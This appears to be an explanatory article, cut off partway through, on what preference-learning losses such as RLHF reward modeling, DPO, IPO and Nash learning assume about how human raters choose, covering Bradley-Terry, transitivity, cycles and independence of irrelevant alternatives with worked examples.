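# What preference-learning losses assume about how human raters make choices

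## How a rater's choice becomes a training signal

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This makes it fluent, but predicting text is a different aim from following instructions well, so developers add a further stage called post-training. In part of this stage, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a training procedure adjusts the model to write more answers like those chosen. The best-known such procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

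Raters, also called annotators or labelers in research papers, are the people who compare answers. A rater supplies only a click or a place in a ranking, but the training procedure requires a reward, a number that represents how good an answer is. A choice model connects the two with a formula for the probability that a rater picks each option, given how good the options are. Psychologists and economists wrote such formulas long before language models existed, and have spent decades recording how people depart from them. Whether the formulas now in use fit raters, and how much it matters if they do not, are open questions in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend.

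### From a click to a number

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers. OpenAI split each ranking into preference pairs, each consisting of the prompt, two answers and a label for the one the rater ranked higher. A ranking of four answers gave six pairs, and a ranking of nine gave thirty-six. OpenAI then used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number for a whole answer.

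Raters pick an answer without assigning it a reward. Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 70 pick A. A is presumably better, but the count alone doesn't determine how much better. To calculate the difference in reward, someone has to choose a link function, the curve that converts this difference into a probability of choice. The usual one is the logistic curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which the Bradley-Terry model uses. In that model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's reward minus B's, so the difference here is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) also presents a model that uses the normal curve. With that curve, the same 70% gives a difference of about 0.52.

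The units of reward are arbitrary, so gaps of 0.85 and 0.52 between A and B do not conflict by themselves. The two curves disagree once there is a second pair to compare. If 95% of raters prefer C to D, the gap between C and D is 2.94 on the logistic curve and 1.64 on the normal curve, or 3.5 and 3.1 times the respective gaps between A and B. Changing the units cannot remove that difference, and the raters' choices on these two pairs fit both curves equally well.

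With a link function in place, developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood: they look for the rewards under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. For one preference pair with winner w and loser l, the loss is

−ln σ(r(w) − r(l)),

where r is the learned reward and the notation leaves out the prompt. Training lowers the average of this quantity over all pairs. Each label pushes the gap toward its winner, with a force equal to the probability that the model still gives to the other answer. At a gap of 0.85 the 70 labels for A each push with a force of 0.3, which makes 21, and the 30 labels for B each push back with a force of 0.7, which also makes 21. The fit comes to rest there. Only differences enter the loss, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues used that freedom to shift the scores until human-written demonstrations averaged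 zero.

Real data sets seldom contain 100 verdicts on one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling, where an answer typically appears in a single comparison, with a public leaderboard that compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. When a pair has only one label, the observed preference is 100%, and the logistic loss has no finite best gap between the two scores because a wider gap always fits a little better. The estimates stay finite mainly because the network gives similar scores to similar answers. The "70%" it learns is in effect a share taken over many related pairs, usually judged by different people.

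### From the reward to the language model

Once the reward model exists, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Pushed far enough, this goes wrong, because the language model reaches kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are inaccurate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. They keep a frozen copy of the language model, the reference model, and measure how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one with a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Training then maximizes

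average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model),

where the KL coefficient β controls how far the model may move. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit over-optimization of the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that it preserves variety, since without it the model can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

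This objective has an exact solution. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, then at the optimum

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. The formula shows why the size of a reward gap matters. Take A and B again, let the reference model give them equal probability, and use the logistic gap of 0.85. With β = 1 the trained model favors A by 7 to 3, the same split as among the raters. With β = 0.1 the odds become about 4,800 to 1. The normal-curve gap of 0.52 gives about 190 to 1 at the same β. A developer can retune β to absorb a difference in overall scale, but one β applies to every pair, so it cannot absorb a difference in the shape of the link.

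### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found that the exact solution makes the separate reward model unnecessary. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts by turning the formula around so that it expresses the reward through the language model:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Taken alone, this is of little use, because Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a preference pair share a prompt and therefore share Z. When one reward is subtracted from the other, Z cancels:

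r(w) − r(l) = β ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)).

Putting the right-hand side into the maximum-likelihood loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−ln σ( β ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ).

The DPO loss can be computed from the probabilities that the two language models assign to the answers, so training is ordinary supervised learning, with no need to sample new answers or use reinforcement learning. In the 70% example, the loss is again lowest when β times the log of the odds equals 0.85, which means odds of 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1. In a test on summarizing forum posts, GPT-4, used as the judge, chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the reinforcement learning version.

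The loss fixes only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the chosen answer's probability can rise relative to the rejected one's while both fall.

DPO keeps the choice model but doesn't train a separate reward model. *DPO Unchained* (2025) divides DPO into three parts: the reward formula that follows from the KL objective, the Bradley-Terry formula that turns rewards into choice probabilities, and the logarithmic loss that compares those probabilities with the labels. Only the Bradley-Terry formula describes how raters choose, and a designer could replace it while keeping the other two parts.

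### Where human comparisons are still used

Much preference data no longer comes from people. In mathematics, a program can check the final result, so developers can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one without a rater. They can do the same for instructions with a checkable condition, such as a request to begin every sentence with the letter g. In other cases, a language model acts as the judge. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, writes that many teams new to the method use no human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Cost is one reason, as he describes a contract of about $500,000 as small.

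The largest developers still use human comparisons. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and a training-data summary for Gemini (Google, July 2026) both list human-preference data in post-training, alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning data. In the December 2025 *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Google scored zero for disclosing how it acquires its data. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data sets for the most popular models, and the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest ones is unknown.

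Chat products also sometimes show ordinary users two answers and ask which is better, and visitors to the public site Arena vote between models. Some companies use such votes only to evaluate models, not to train them. Many applications also collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that borrows from prospect theory, can train on these ratings without paired answers.

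### Two readings of "the loss assumes"

Labels from a checker or an AI judge go into the same loss functions as labels from people. A DPO loss over pairs of right and wrong solutions has the Bradley-Terry form, even though no rater chose between the solutions. So the statement "this loss assumes that raters choose in a certain way" needs careful reading, because writers use it to mean two different things.

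On the behavioral reading, a preference model is a claim about how the data arose. Sun and colleagues spell out one such claim for Bradley-Terry: each answer has a fixed true reward, each rater judges it with a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. Because the claim is about actual raters, experiments on people can be evidence against it.

The statement can also describe only the shape of the loss, a curve that penalizes the model for scoring the loser above the winner. On this reading, the formula is a tool for fitting the model. Similarly, least squares is the maximum-likelihood method when errors are normally distributed, but people also use it to fit useful straight lines to data whose errors are not.

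*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses only the loss-shape reading. It makes no assumption about how preferences arise and treats the task as classification, where the goal is to predict which of two answers won. Any suitable classification loss then yields a training method. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss, which is zero once the winner's reward leads by a fixed margin, gives SLiC. The reward gap learned from the same votes depends on the loss. The table shows the gap that minimizes each loss for one pair of answers taken alone, with the margin set to 1 for the squared and hinge losses.

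| Loss | 70% pick A | 95% pick A | 100% pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry, DPO) | 0.85 | 2.94 | no limit |
| Normal-curve likelihood | 0.52 | 1.64 | no limit |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

The hinge loss ignores the size of the majority, which would make it a strange theory of human choice. In a summarization task, though, Tang and colleagues found that the loss variants performed similarly once they tuned β for each. This is decent evidence that the exact curve made little difference to the finished model on that task, but it is not evidence that raters follow any of the curves.

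*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives DPO's loss both as the likelihood of a Bradley-Terry model, where β sets how noisy raters' choices are, and as a smoothed hinge loss, whose corner sharpens as β grows. If the loss is read as a model of raters' choices, a developer who changes β to keep the trained model closer to the reference model also changes the assumption about how noisy those choices are.

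Wills and colleagues show that if a predictor can give any number to any pair of answers, minimizing the logistic loss recovers the true log-odds of choice, and with them the majority's pick, however raters choose. The restriction comes from writing each prediction as one score minus another. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. The score differences must add up, so the gap between A and C has to be 1.69, which implies that 84% prefer A to C. If only 75% do, the raters' ranking is still consistent, but no three scores can reproduce all three percentages, however large the network.

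*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry loss finds the closest fit, in KL divergence, to whatever preferences the data contain, weighting each pair by how often it is compared. When no set of scores fits those preferences exactly, the learned reward is a compromise that depends partly on which pairs the developers chose to show. The paper also describes data that satisfy Bradley-Terry exactly even though nobody made a choice, because every winner is drawn from a "good" text generator and every loser, independently, from a "bad" one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also proves guarantees for preference losses that hold when Bradley-Terry is false, with added terms for the misfit.

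How much protection the loss-shape reading offers depends on how the reward is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put answers in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best answer. The right order is enough when a system generates several answers and keeps the top one. It is not enough under a KL penalty, because the trained model's odds then depend on the size of every gap in reward, as the difference between 190 to 1 and 4,800 to 1 showed. Using a learned reward to measure how much people value an answer also requires the behavioral reading, because the number has that meaning only if the assumed account of how raters choose is true.

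## The Bradley-Terry model

The logistic curve in most preference losses is much older than language models. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) traces learning from comparisons back to Thurstone, Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry. In 1927, Louis Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two things perceives each with a normally distributed random error and picks whichever seems greater. In 1929, Ernst Zermelo ranked chess players by giving each a strength and setting a player's chance of winning equal to their share of the two strengths combined, so a player of strength 7 has a 70% chance of beating a player of strength 3. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula in 1952 for experiments in which judges compare items in pairs. Writing each strength as e^r turns the share into σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which is the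 form that reward models use.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived this rule for human choice from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. In 1973 the economist Daniel McFadden connected the rule to Thurstone's model by showing which distribution of errors produces it. Economists call the result a random utility model. According to Sun and colleagues, the 2017 paper by Christiano and co-authors that established the standard approach to RLHF presented the formula as a special case of Luce's rule, and later work on language models applied it directly.

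### Deriving the logistic curve

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the standard random utility setup. When choosing, the rater perceives answer A as worth r(A) + ε_A and answer B as worth r(B) + ε_B, where the ε terms are noise, and picks the answer with the higher total. Suppose the two noise terms are independent and each follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

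Let d = r(A) − r(B). If A's noise happens to equal t, the rater picks A whenever B's noise is below t + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−(t+d))). Averaging over all values of t, weighted by the Gumbel density e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)), gives

P(A over B) = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)(1 + e^(−d))) dt.

Substituting u = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)), or σ(d). With noisier judgments, d would be divided by a constant, the inverse of the rationality coefficient b in the Boltzmann rationality model.

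Thurstone's model assumes normal noise instead. The difference between the two noise terms is then also normal, and the probability of choosing A is Φ(d) in suitable units, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Sun and colleagues, citing work on rating chess players, say the logistic version is usually preferred because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient. Neither reason comes from studying people who compare text.

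### The premises

The formula depends on five assumptions. A single number measures how good an answer is, and the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' numbers. Preferences are transitive, so raters who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. The noise has a logistic tail, and each judgment is independent of the others.

A single reward per answer can reflect several qualities if raters always weight them the same way, such as by giving accuracy twice the weight of style. The single-reward assumption fails when the weights change from pair to pair, for example if raters compare two technical answers on accuracy but compare a technical answer with a chatty one on readability. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) simulates such switching with UltraFeedback, a data set that scores each answer separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness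 and helpfulness. In one pattern, A scores above B on honesty, B above C on helpfulness, and C above A on honesty. Such triples show what would happen if raters switched criteria this way, but they are not evidence that raters do.

The premise that only the difference in reward matters looks weaker. Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe. A and C are equally good recipes for different dishes, and B is a copy of A with a spelling mistake. Raters split evenly between A and C, but 95% pick A over B because the mistake is the only difference. Under the model, the even split means that A and C have equal rewards, so 95% of raters should also pick C over B. But someone who prefers the dish in A will probably still prefer it with a spelling mistake, so the real figure should be only a little above 50%. The prediction fails because the derivation assumes that a rater's errors about each response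 are independent, while the errors about A and B are correlated because the two recipes share nearly all their text.

The logistic tail is hard to test. If 95% of raters prefer A to B and 95% prefer B to C, the logistic curve implies that C beats A once in 362 comparisons, while the normal curve implies about once in 2,000. Telling the curves apart would take thousands of votes on one pair, and reward-model data usually contain one vote per pair. Misclicks may matter more than the choice of curve. If raters hit the wrong button 2% of the time, agreement on any pair will average at most 98%, however large the gap in quality.

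The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the labels, which treats them as independent, but in some data sets they plainly are not. One InstructGPT rater could produce 36 preference pairs with a single ranking. Ouyang and colleagues found that these pairs were so correlated that shuffling them into one data set made the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a ranking together in training. The Bradley-Terry formula can still hold for each pair despite this correlation. Sun and colleagues note that if every answer has its own Gumbel error, the difference between any two errors is logistic, even though differences that share an answer are not independent. However, the 36 pairs contain less information than 36 separate judgments would.

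### Transitivity and cycles

Most critics of Bradley-Terry begin with transitivity, but the model requires more than a consistent order. In the earlier example, where A beats B and B beats C at 70% each, the model multiplies the two odds of 7 to 3 to predict that A beats C with odds of 49 to 9, or 84.5%. (Normal noise would give 85.3%.) In general, according to Pukdee and colleagues, Bradley-Terry fits if and only if each answer can be assigned a positive number so that the odds on every pair equal the ratio of the two answers' numbers. For any three answers, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore multiply to 1.

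If A beats C at only 75%, the order holds but the condition fails. When all three pairs are shown equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit then predicts 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 79% for A over C. The fit gets every majority right but overstates the gap between A and C. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, that error makes the trained model's odds of A over C about ten times too high. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes such data as transitive but with a cyclic component.

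The model does worse on a true cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If raters see the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, although predicting each pair's majority choice would be right 70% of the time. At equal rewards, the votes on A against B contribute 0.2 per comparison to the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to A's reward, and the votes on C against A contribute −0.2, so they cancel. More generally, when every pair appears equally often, the fitted rewards rank answers by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. In this cycle, every answer wins half the time, so all three tie.

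A developer who shows raters some pairs more often than others creates a ranking where none exists. If raters see A against B ten times as often as the other two pairs, the best fit puts A first, C second and B last. It predicts a 67% chance that A beats B, but only a 41% chance that B beats C and the same chance that C beats A, even though most raters prefer B to C and C to A.

An individual rater's preferences may form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a long-standing research question and cites Amos Tversky's 1969 work on intransitive preferences. A group's preferences can also form a cycle when no member's do. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, and it is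 one reason pooling different raters' preferences causes problems.

Preferences between language models can form a cycle even when a single rater ranks the answers consistently. Munos and colleagues give an example with three policies (rules for producing answers), each of which beats the next with probability 5/9. Those numbers arise if a rater gives nine answers the scores 1 to 9 and always picks the answer with the higher score. One policy chooses at random among answers 2, 4 and 9, another among 1, 6 and 8, and the third among 3, 5 and 7. The 2-4-9 policy beats 1-6-8 in five of the nine matchups, 1-6-8 beats 3-5-7 in five, and 3-5-7 beats 2-4-9 in five.

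### How often cycles occur

Training data show little about how often human raters' preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Detecting such a cycle requires votes on all three pairs, but most answers appear in only one comparison. A rater who ranks four answers has no way to report a cycle.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human judgments of long answers to questions. Its largest source draws on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment is labeled as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. These labels cannot form a cycle either, because each preferred comment must be later and higher-scoring than the other. The paper also tests AI judges for transitivity, but their consistency cannot show how often human preferences form cycles.

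A rate of cyclic preferences measured on people would need a baseline, because noisy choices create cycles even when Bradley-Terry is exactly true. If three answers are equally good and raters cast one independent vote on each pair, a quarter of the triples will look cyclic. If raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 84.5%, about 15% will. A better test is to compare how often cycles run in each direction. Under Bradley-Terry with independent votes, the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" is exactly as likely as its reverse, so a persistent excess of one direction is evidence against the model.

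Theoretical estimates of how often majority cycles occur can be high, but they depend on assumptions about raters. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with three or more raters, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. One version of the proof assumes each rater has a random ranking, with all rankings equally likely. Under that assumption, three raters ranking three answers produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Real raters agree far more than this, at least about very bad answers, so the assumption is a poor guide to how often cycles occur in practice.

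### What a misfit costs

When no set of rewards reproduces the raters' preferences, the loss cannot get as low as an unrestricted predictor's would. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch with a quantity they call triangle-curl. For any three answers A, B and C, they sum the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Triangle-curl is the average square of that sum over random triples, and they prove that it is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds.

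They also prove that the best possible rewards have an excess loss of at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If the raters' choice probabilities and the model's predictions all lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is also at least δ²/6 of the triangle-curl. For the 70% cycle, with each of the three answers equally likely to be drawn, the lower bound is about 0.02 and the upper bound about 0.06. The actual excess is 0.055, on top of an unavoidable loss of 0.638. A third of the draws pair an answer with itself and add no excess. Neither a larger neural network nor more data can remove the excess loss that comes from triangle-curl.

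The excess loss also limits how far DPO's accuracy can fall below the best achievable. Wills and colleagues count a prediction as correct when training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. The shortfall is at most the square root of twice the excess loss, but it can be smaller. In the example with 70%, 70% and 75%, it is zero despite the excess loss, because DPO predicts all three majorities correctly.

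Dong and colleagues divide the excess loss differently. One part arises when the network represents two answers identically, and the other when no single reward can fit the preferences among the answers it represents differently. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more preference cycles. In tests on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi preferences and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A richer representation cannot raise the best achievable total, because the network could in principle leave the extra detail unused. The increase beyond the intermediate level therefore presumably comes from the fitting procedure.

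### Near-unanimous labels and identity preference optimization

The lower bound from Wills and colleagues does not cover preferences at or near 100%, where Bradley-Terry has a different problem. The fitted gap is the log-odds, which grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%. It is 2.2 when 90% of raters agree, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, if nine raters in a thousand change their vote and agreement rises from 99% to 99.9%, the trained model's odds are multiplied by about ten billion.

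*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines the extreme case in which raters always prefer A to B. The reward gap between them is then infinite, and the optimal policy gives B zero probability whatever the value of β, so the penalty meant to keep the model near its reference has no effect. Small samples often look like this even when raters disagree. If 80% of raters would pick A, three independent labels will all favor A about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. A separate reward model gives some protection, because developers regularize it and its rewards stay finite. DPO lacks this protection because it trains no separate reward model.

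Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the log-odds of winning, which can grow without limit, with the probability of winning. The policy maximizes the average probability that its answer beats one from a fixed comparison distribution, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the KL penalty only has to balance a finite reward. If the reference model gives answers A and B 50% each and raters always prefer A, then against an opponent drawn evenly from the two, A wins 75% of the time and B wins 25%, counting a tie as half a win. The optimal probability of A is then σ(0.5/β), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, whereas DPO would go to 100% in both cases.

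For a preference pair with winner w and loser l, the IPO loss is

( ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)) − 1/(2β) )².

IPO training therefore aims for a fixed gap of 1/(2β) instead of an ever wider one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on three abstract options, with one label per pair and a consistent order. DPO moved all the probability to the top option at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large. They did not train language models. Tang and colleagues found little difference between the two losses on summarization once each had a well-chosen β. The argument about unanimous labels is sound, but developers who stop training early or tune β carefully may already avoid most of the harm.

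Bareilles and colleagues point out that when the gap is already wider than the fixed target, another vote for the winner narrows the gap. The target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO reverses the reference model's order only if its margin exceeds the reference model's bias toward the losing answer. At β = 0.1 the margin is 5, which can overturn odds of up to about 148 to 1. If the losing answer is 1,000 times as likely as the winner under the reference model, it is still about 7 times as likely under a perfectly trained IPO model.

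IPO doesn't handle cycles either. It drops the Bradley-Terry formula but still summarizes each answer with one number, its average win rate, which is 50% for all three answers in the 70% cycle.

### Losses that need only the right order

Sun and colleagues defend reward models while assuming only that raters are more likely to choose the better answer as the gap in true reward grows. This probability can follow any increasing curve, so the logistic and normal models are both special cases. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the noise, a reward model that agrees with nearly all the labels also puts most pairs in the order of their true rewards.

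This permits a simpler training method, which splits each preference pair into two examples, labels the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and a single answer. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. They estimate how likely an answer is to win against a random opponent. The method needs neither the logistic link between two answers nor the pairing itself.

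If the system uses only the order of the answers, the logistic tail no longer matters here. But the weaker assumption still fails for the misspelled recipe, where a tiny gap in reward gives 95% agreement and a much larger gap could give less. The assumption also requires a correct order to exist, and the 70% cycle has none. Every answer in the cycle wins half its comparisons, so the classifier's scores tie, as the Bradley-Terry rewards do.

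### Nash learning and cyclic preference models

Munos and colleagues replace the single reward with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The model can represent a cycle because its probabilities for A over B and B over C don't determine its probability for A over C. It is also much less sensitive to which pairs the developers show raters. Given enough data, it would learn 70% for every pair in the cycle even if raters saw one pair ten times as often as the others.

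Without rewards, "the best answer" needs a new definition. Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy whose worst-case win rate against any other policy is highest:

π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Game theorists call the solution a Nash equilibrium. In the 70% cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy gives each answer with probability one third, so no opponent can beat it more than half the time.

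A policy that maximizes Bradley-Terry reward can be less stable than the Nash policy when the mix of raters changes. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of rater choosing among A, B and C, each with a firm preference on one pair and indifferent on the other two. One type prefers B to A, another A to C, and another C to B. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of raters, A has a slightly higher reward than the others, and the reward-maximizing policy always chooses A. A small shift in the shares can make it switch entirely to B. The Nash policy chooses A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%, and these probabilities change smoothly as the shares change. This comparison leaves out the KL penalty. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the same Bradley-Terry rewards produce a policy that chooses A about 45% of the time, C 32% and B 23%.

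Munos and colleagues also show that maximizing reward and maximizing preference can conflict even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0, while another earns 10 a fifth of the time and −1 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average reward, 1.2, but raters prefer the first in about 58% of comparisons. Which policy is better depends on whether the size of a reward gap measures anything besides how often raters will prefer one response to another.

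Their Nash-MD algorithm approximates the equilibrium by having the language model write one answer and an opponent, a blend of the current model and the initial one, write another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of which answer wins. In a simplified setting where the policy is a table of probabilities, they prove that the algorithm converges to the equilibrium of a KL-regularized game. Later, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) introduced another algorithm for finding the equilibrium, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extended the approach to diffusion models, which generate images.

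Other designs still describe each answer compactly, but with several numbers instead of one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) compares two of these designs on sets of four answers built from UltraFeedback scores, in which one answer beats the rest and the other three form a cycle. Both models first reached 75% accuracy, which is what a model gets by learning the three pairs with the dominant answer and guessing on the other three. They then learned the cycle, except for a version limited to two numbers per answer. A single reward would also have stopped at 75%. The experimenters created these cycles, and the practical gain depends on how many cycles occur in human raters' choices.

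## Whether a third option changes the choice between two

Raters sometimes choose from more than two answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula extends easily to longer menus. The probability of picking answer A is e^r(A) divided by the sum of e^r over every answer on the menu. Dividing A's probability by B's cancels the sum and leaves e^(r(A) − r(B)), so the odds of A over B are the same whatever else is on the menu. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and it is the axiom from which Luce derived the rule. For any two menus S and T that both contain A and B, it requires

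P(A from S) / P(B from S) = P(A from T) / P(B from T).

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this assumption fails with three guesses at a person's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. "Dog" and "cat" then have equal rewards, and "feline" has the same reward because it means the same as "cat". When all three words are offered, the formula gives each a third of the choices. But dog lovers have no reason to switch to a synonym for "cat", so "dog" should keep half the choices. If the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", the odds of "dog" over "cat" rise from 1 to 2. Text is especially prone to this problem because most answers have many near-equivalent wordings.

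### When the more popular answer gets the lower reward

Suppose 60% of raters prefer type 1 answers, 40% prefer type 2, and none care which answer of their preferred type they get. Each menu has two type 1 answers and one type 2 answer. The 60% split evenly between the two type 1 answers, so each gets 30% of the choices and the type 2 answer gets 40%. Maximum likelihood matches these shares exactly by making the reward for type 2 higher than for type 1 by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If the raters had seen one answer of each type, the choices would have split 60 to 40, and the fitted reward would correctly have favored type 1 by ln(3/2), or 0.41. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a reference model that gives all the answers equal probability, training on pairs gives odds of 58 to 1 in favor of a type 1 answer over a type 2 answer, while training on the menus of three gives odds of 18 to 1 in favor of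 the type 2 answer.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version for menus of three or more answers written by the model being trained. If type 1's average share of the answers on mixed menus exceeds the share of people who prefer type 1, then with enough data the trained model almost always writes type 2. In their simulation, the model initially writes type 1 answers 80% of the time. Type 1 then makes up about 66% of the answers on mixed menus of four, more than the 60% of people who prefer it, so training pushes the model toward the less popular type. On a mixed menu of two, each type is always half of the answers, so training favors the type most people prefer.

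They also trained a reward model on answers to one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5's answers tended to be brief, and GPT-4's tended to be more informative. One training set had 800 menus with one answer from each model, and the other had 800 menus with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The simulated raters picked one of GPT-4's answers in about 70% of cases with both kinds of menu.

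On 1,000 new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the simulated choices, roughly the best possible when 30% of raters have the minority taste. The one trained on menus of four got fewer than 50% right because it tended to give GPT-3.5's answers higher scores. In a menu of four, the majority's 70% of choices are divided among three answers, so each gets about 23%, less than the 30% that go to the single answer from GPT-3.5. The experiment shows the failure can occur in a neural reward model as well as in a toy calculation. It is weak evidence about people, because the researchers gave the simulated raters exactly the two tastes that produce the failure.

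Standard pairwise reward modeling and DPO largely avoid this failure because with only two answers, no third can split the vote. Inclusive learning and the original form of SLiC fail even on pairs because they compare the raw probabilities of answers, whereas DPO compares how far those probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Inclusive learning aims to produce each type of answer as often as people prefer it. In the 60-40 example, it makes each type 1 answer 1.5 times as probable as each type 2 answer. If there are 10 type 1 answers and 100 type 2 answers, type 1 gets only 15/115, or 13%, of the total probability instead of 60%. Xu and colleagues predict that these methods favor long answers, which can be worded in more ways, but did not test this.

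Adding a near-duplicate answer to the data can still shift the standard pairwise fit when the fit pools raters with different tastes, as *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) states that pairwise RLHF violates IIA, but there IIA means a condition from voting theory, namely that a group's choice between two answers should not depend on how its members rank a third.

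### Near-copies, compromises and decoys

In the pet example, each person's preferences are consistent, and IIA fails only because the population is mixed. Psychologists and marketing researchers have described three effects that can also make IIA fail for a single person.

The similarity effect occurs when a new option takes most of its choices from the option it resembles. The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem in 1960 with an example of two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers retold with a red bus and a blue bus. The effect can arise in a single listener whose liking for both recordings rises and falls with mood, because the errors in how the listener values the two are then correlated.

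The compromise effect occurs when a third option makes an existing one more appealing by making it look like the middle choice. A rater might prefer a short answer to a medium-length one, but switch to the medium one when a very long answer is also offered.

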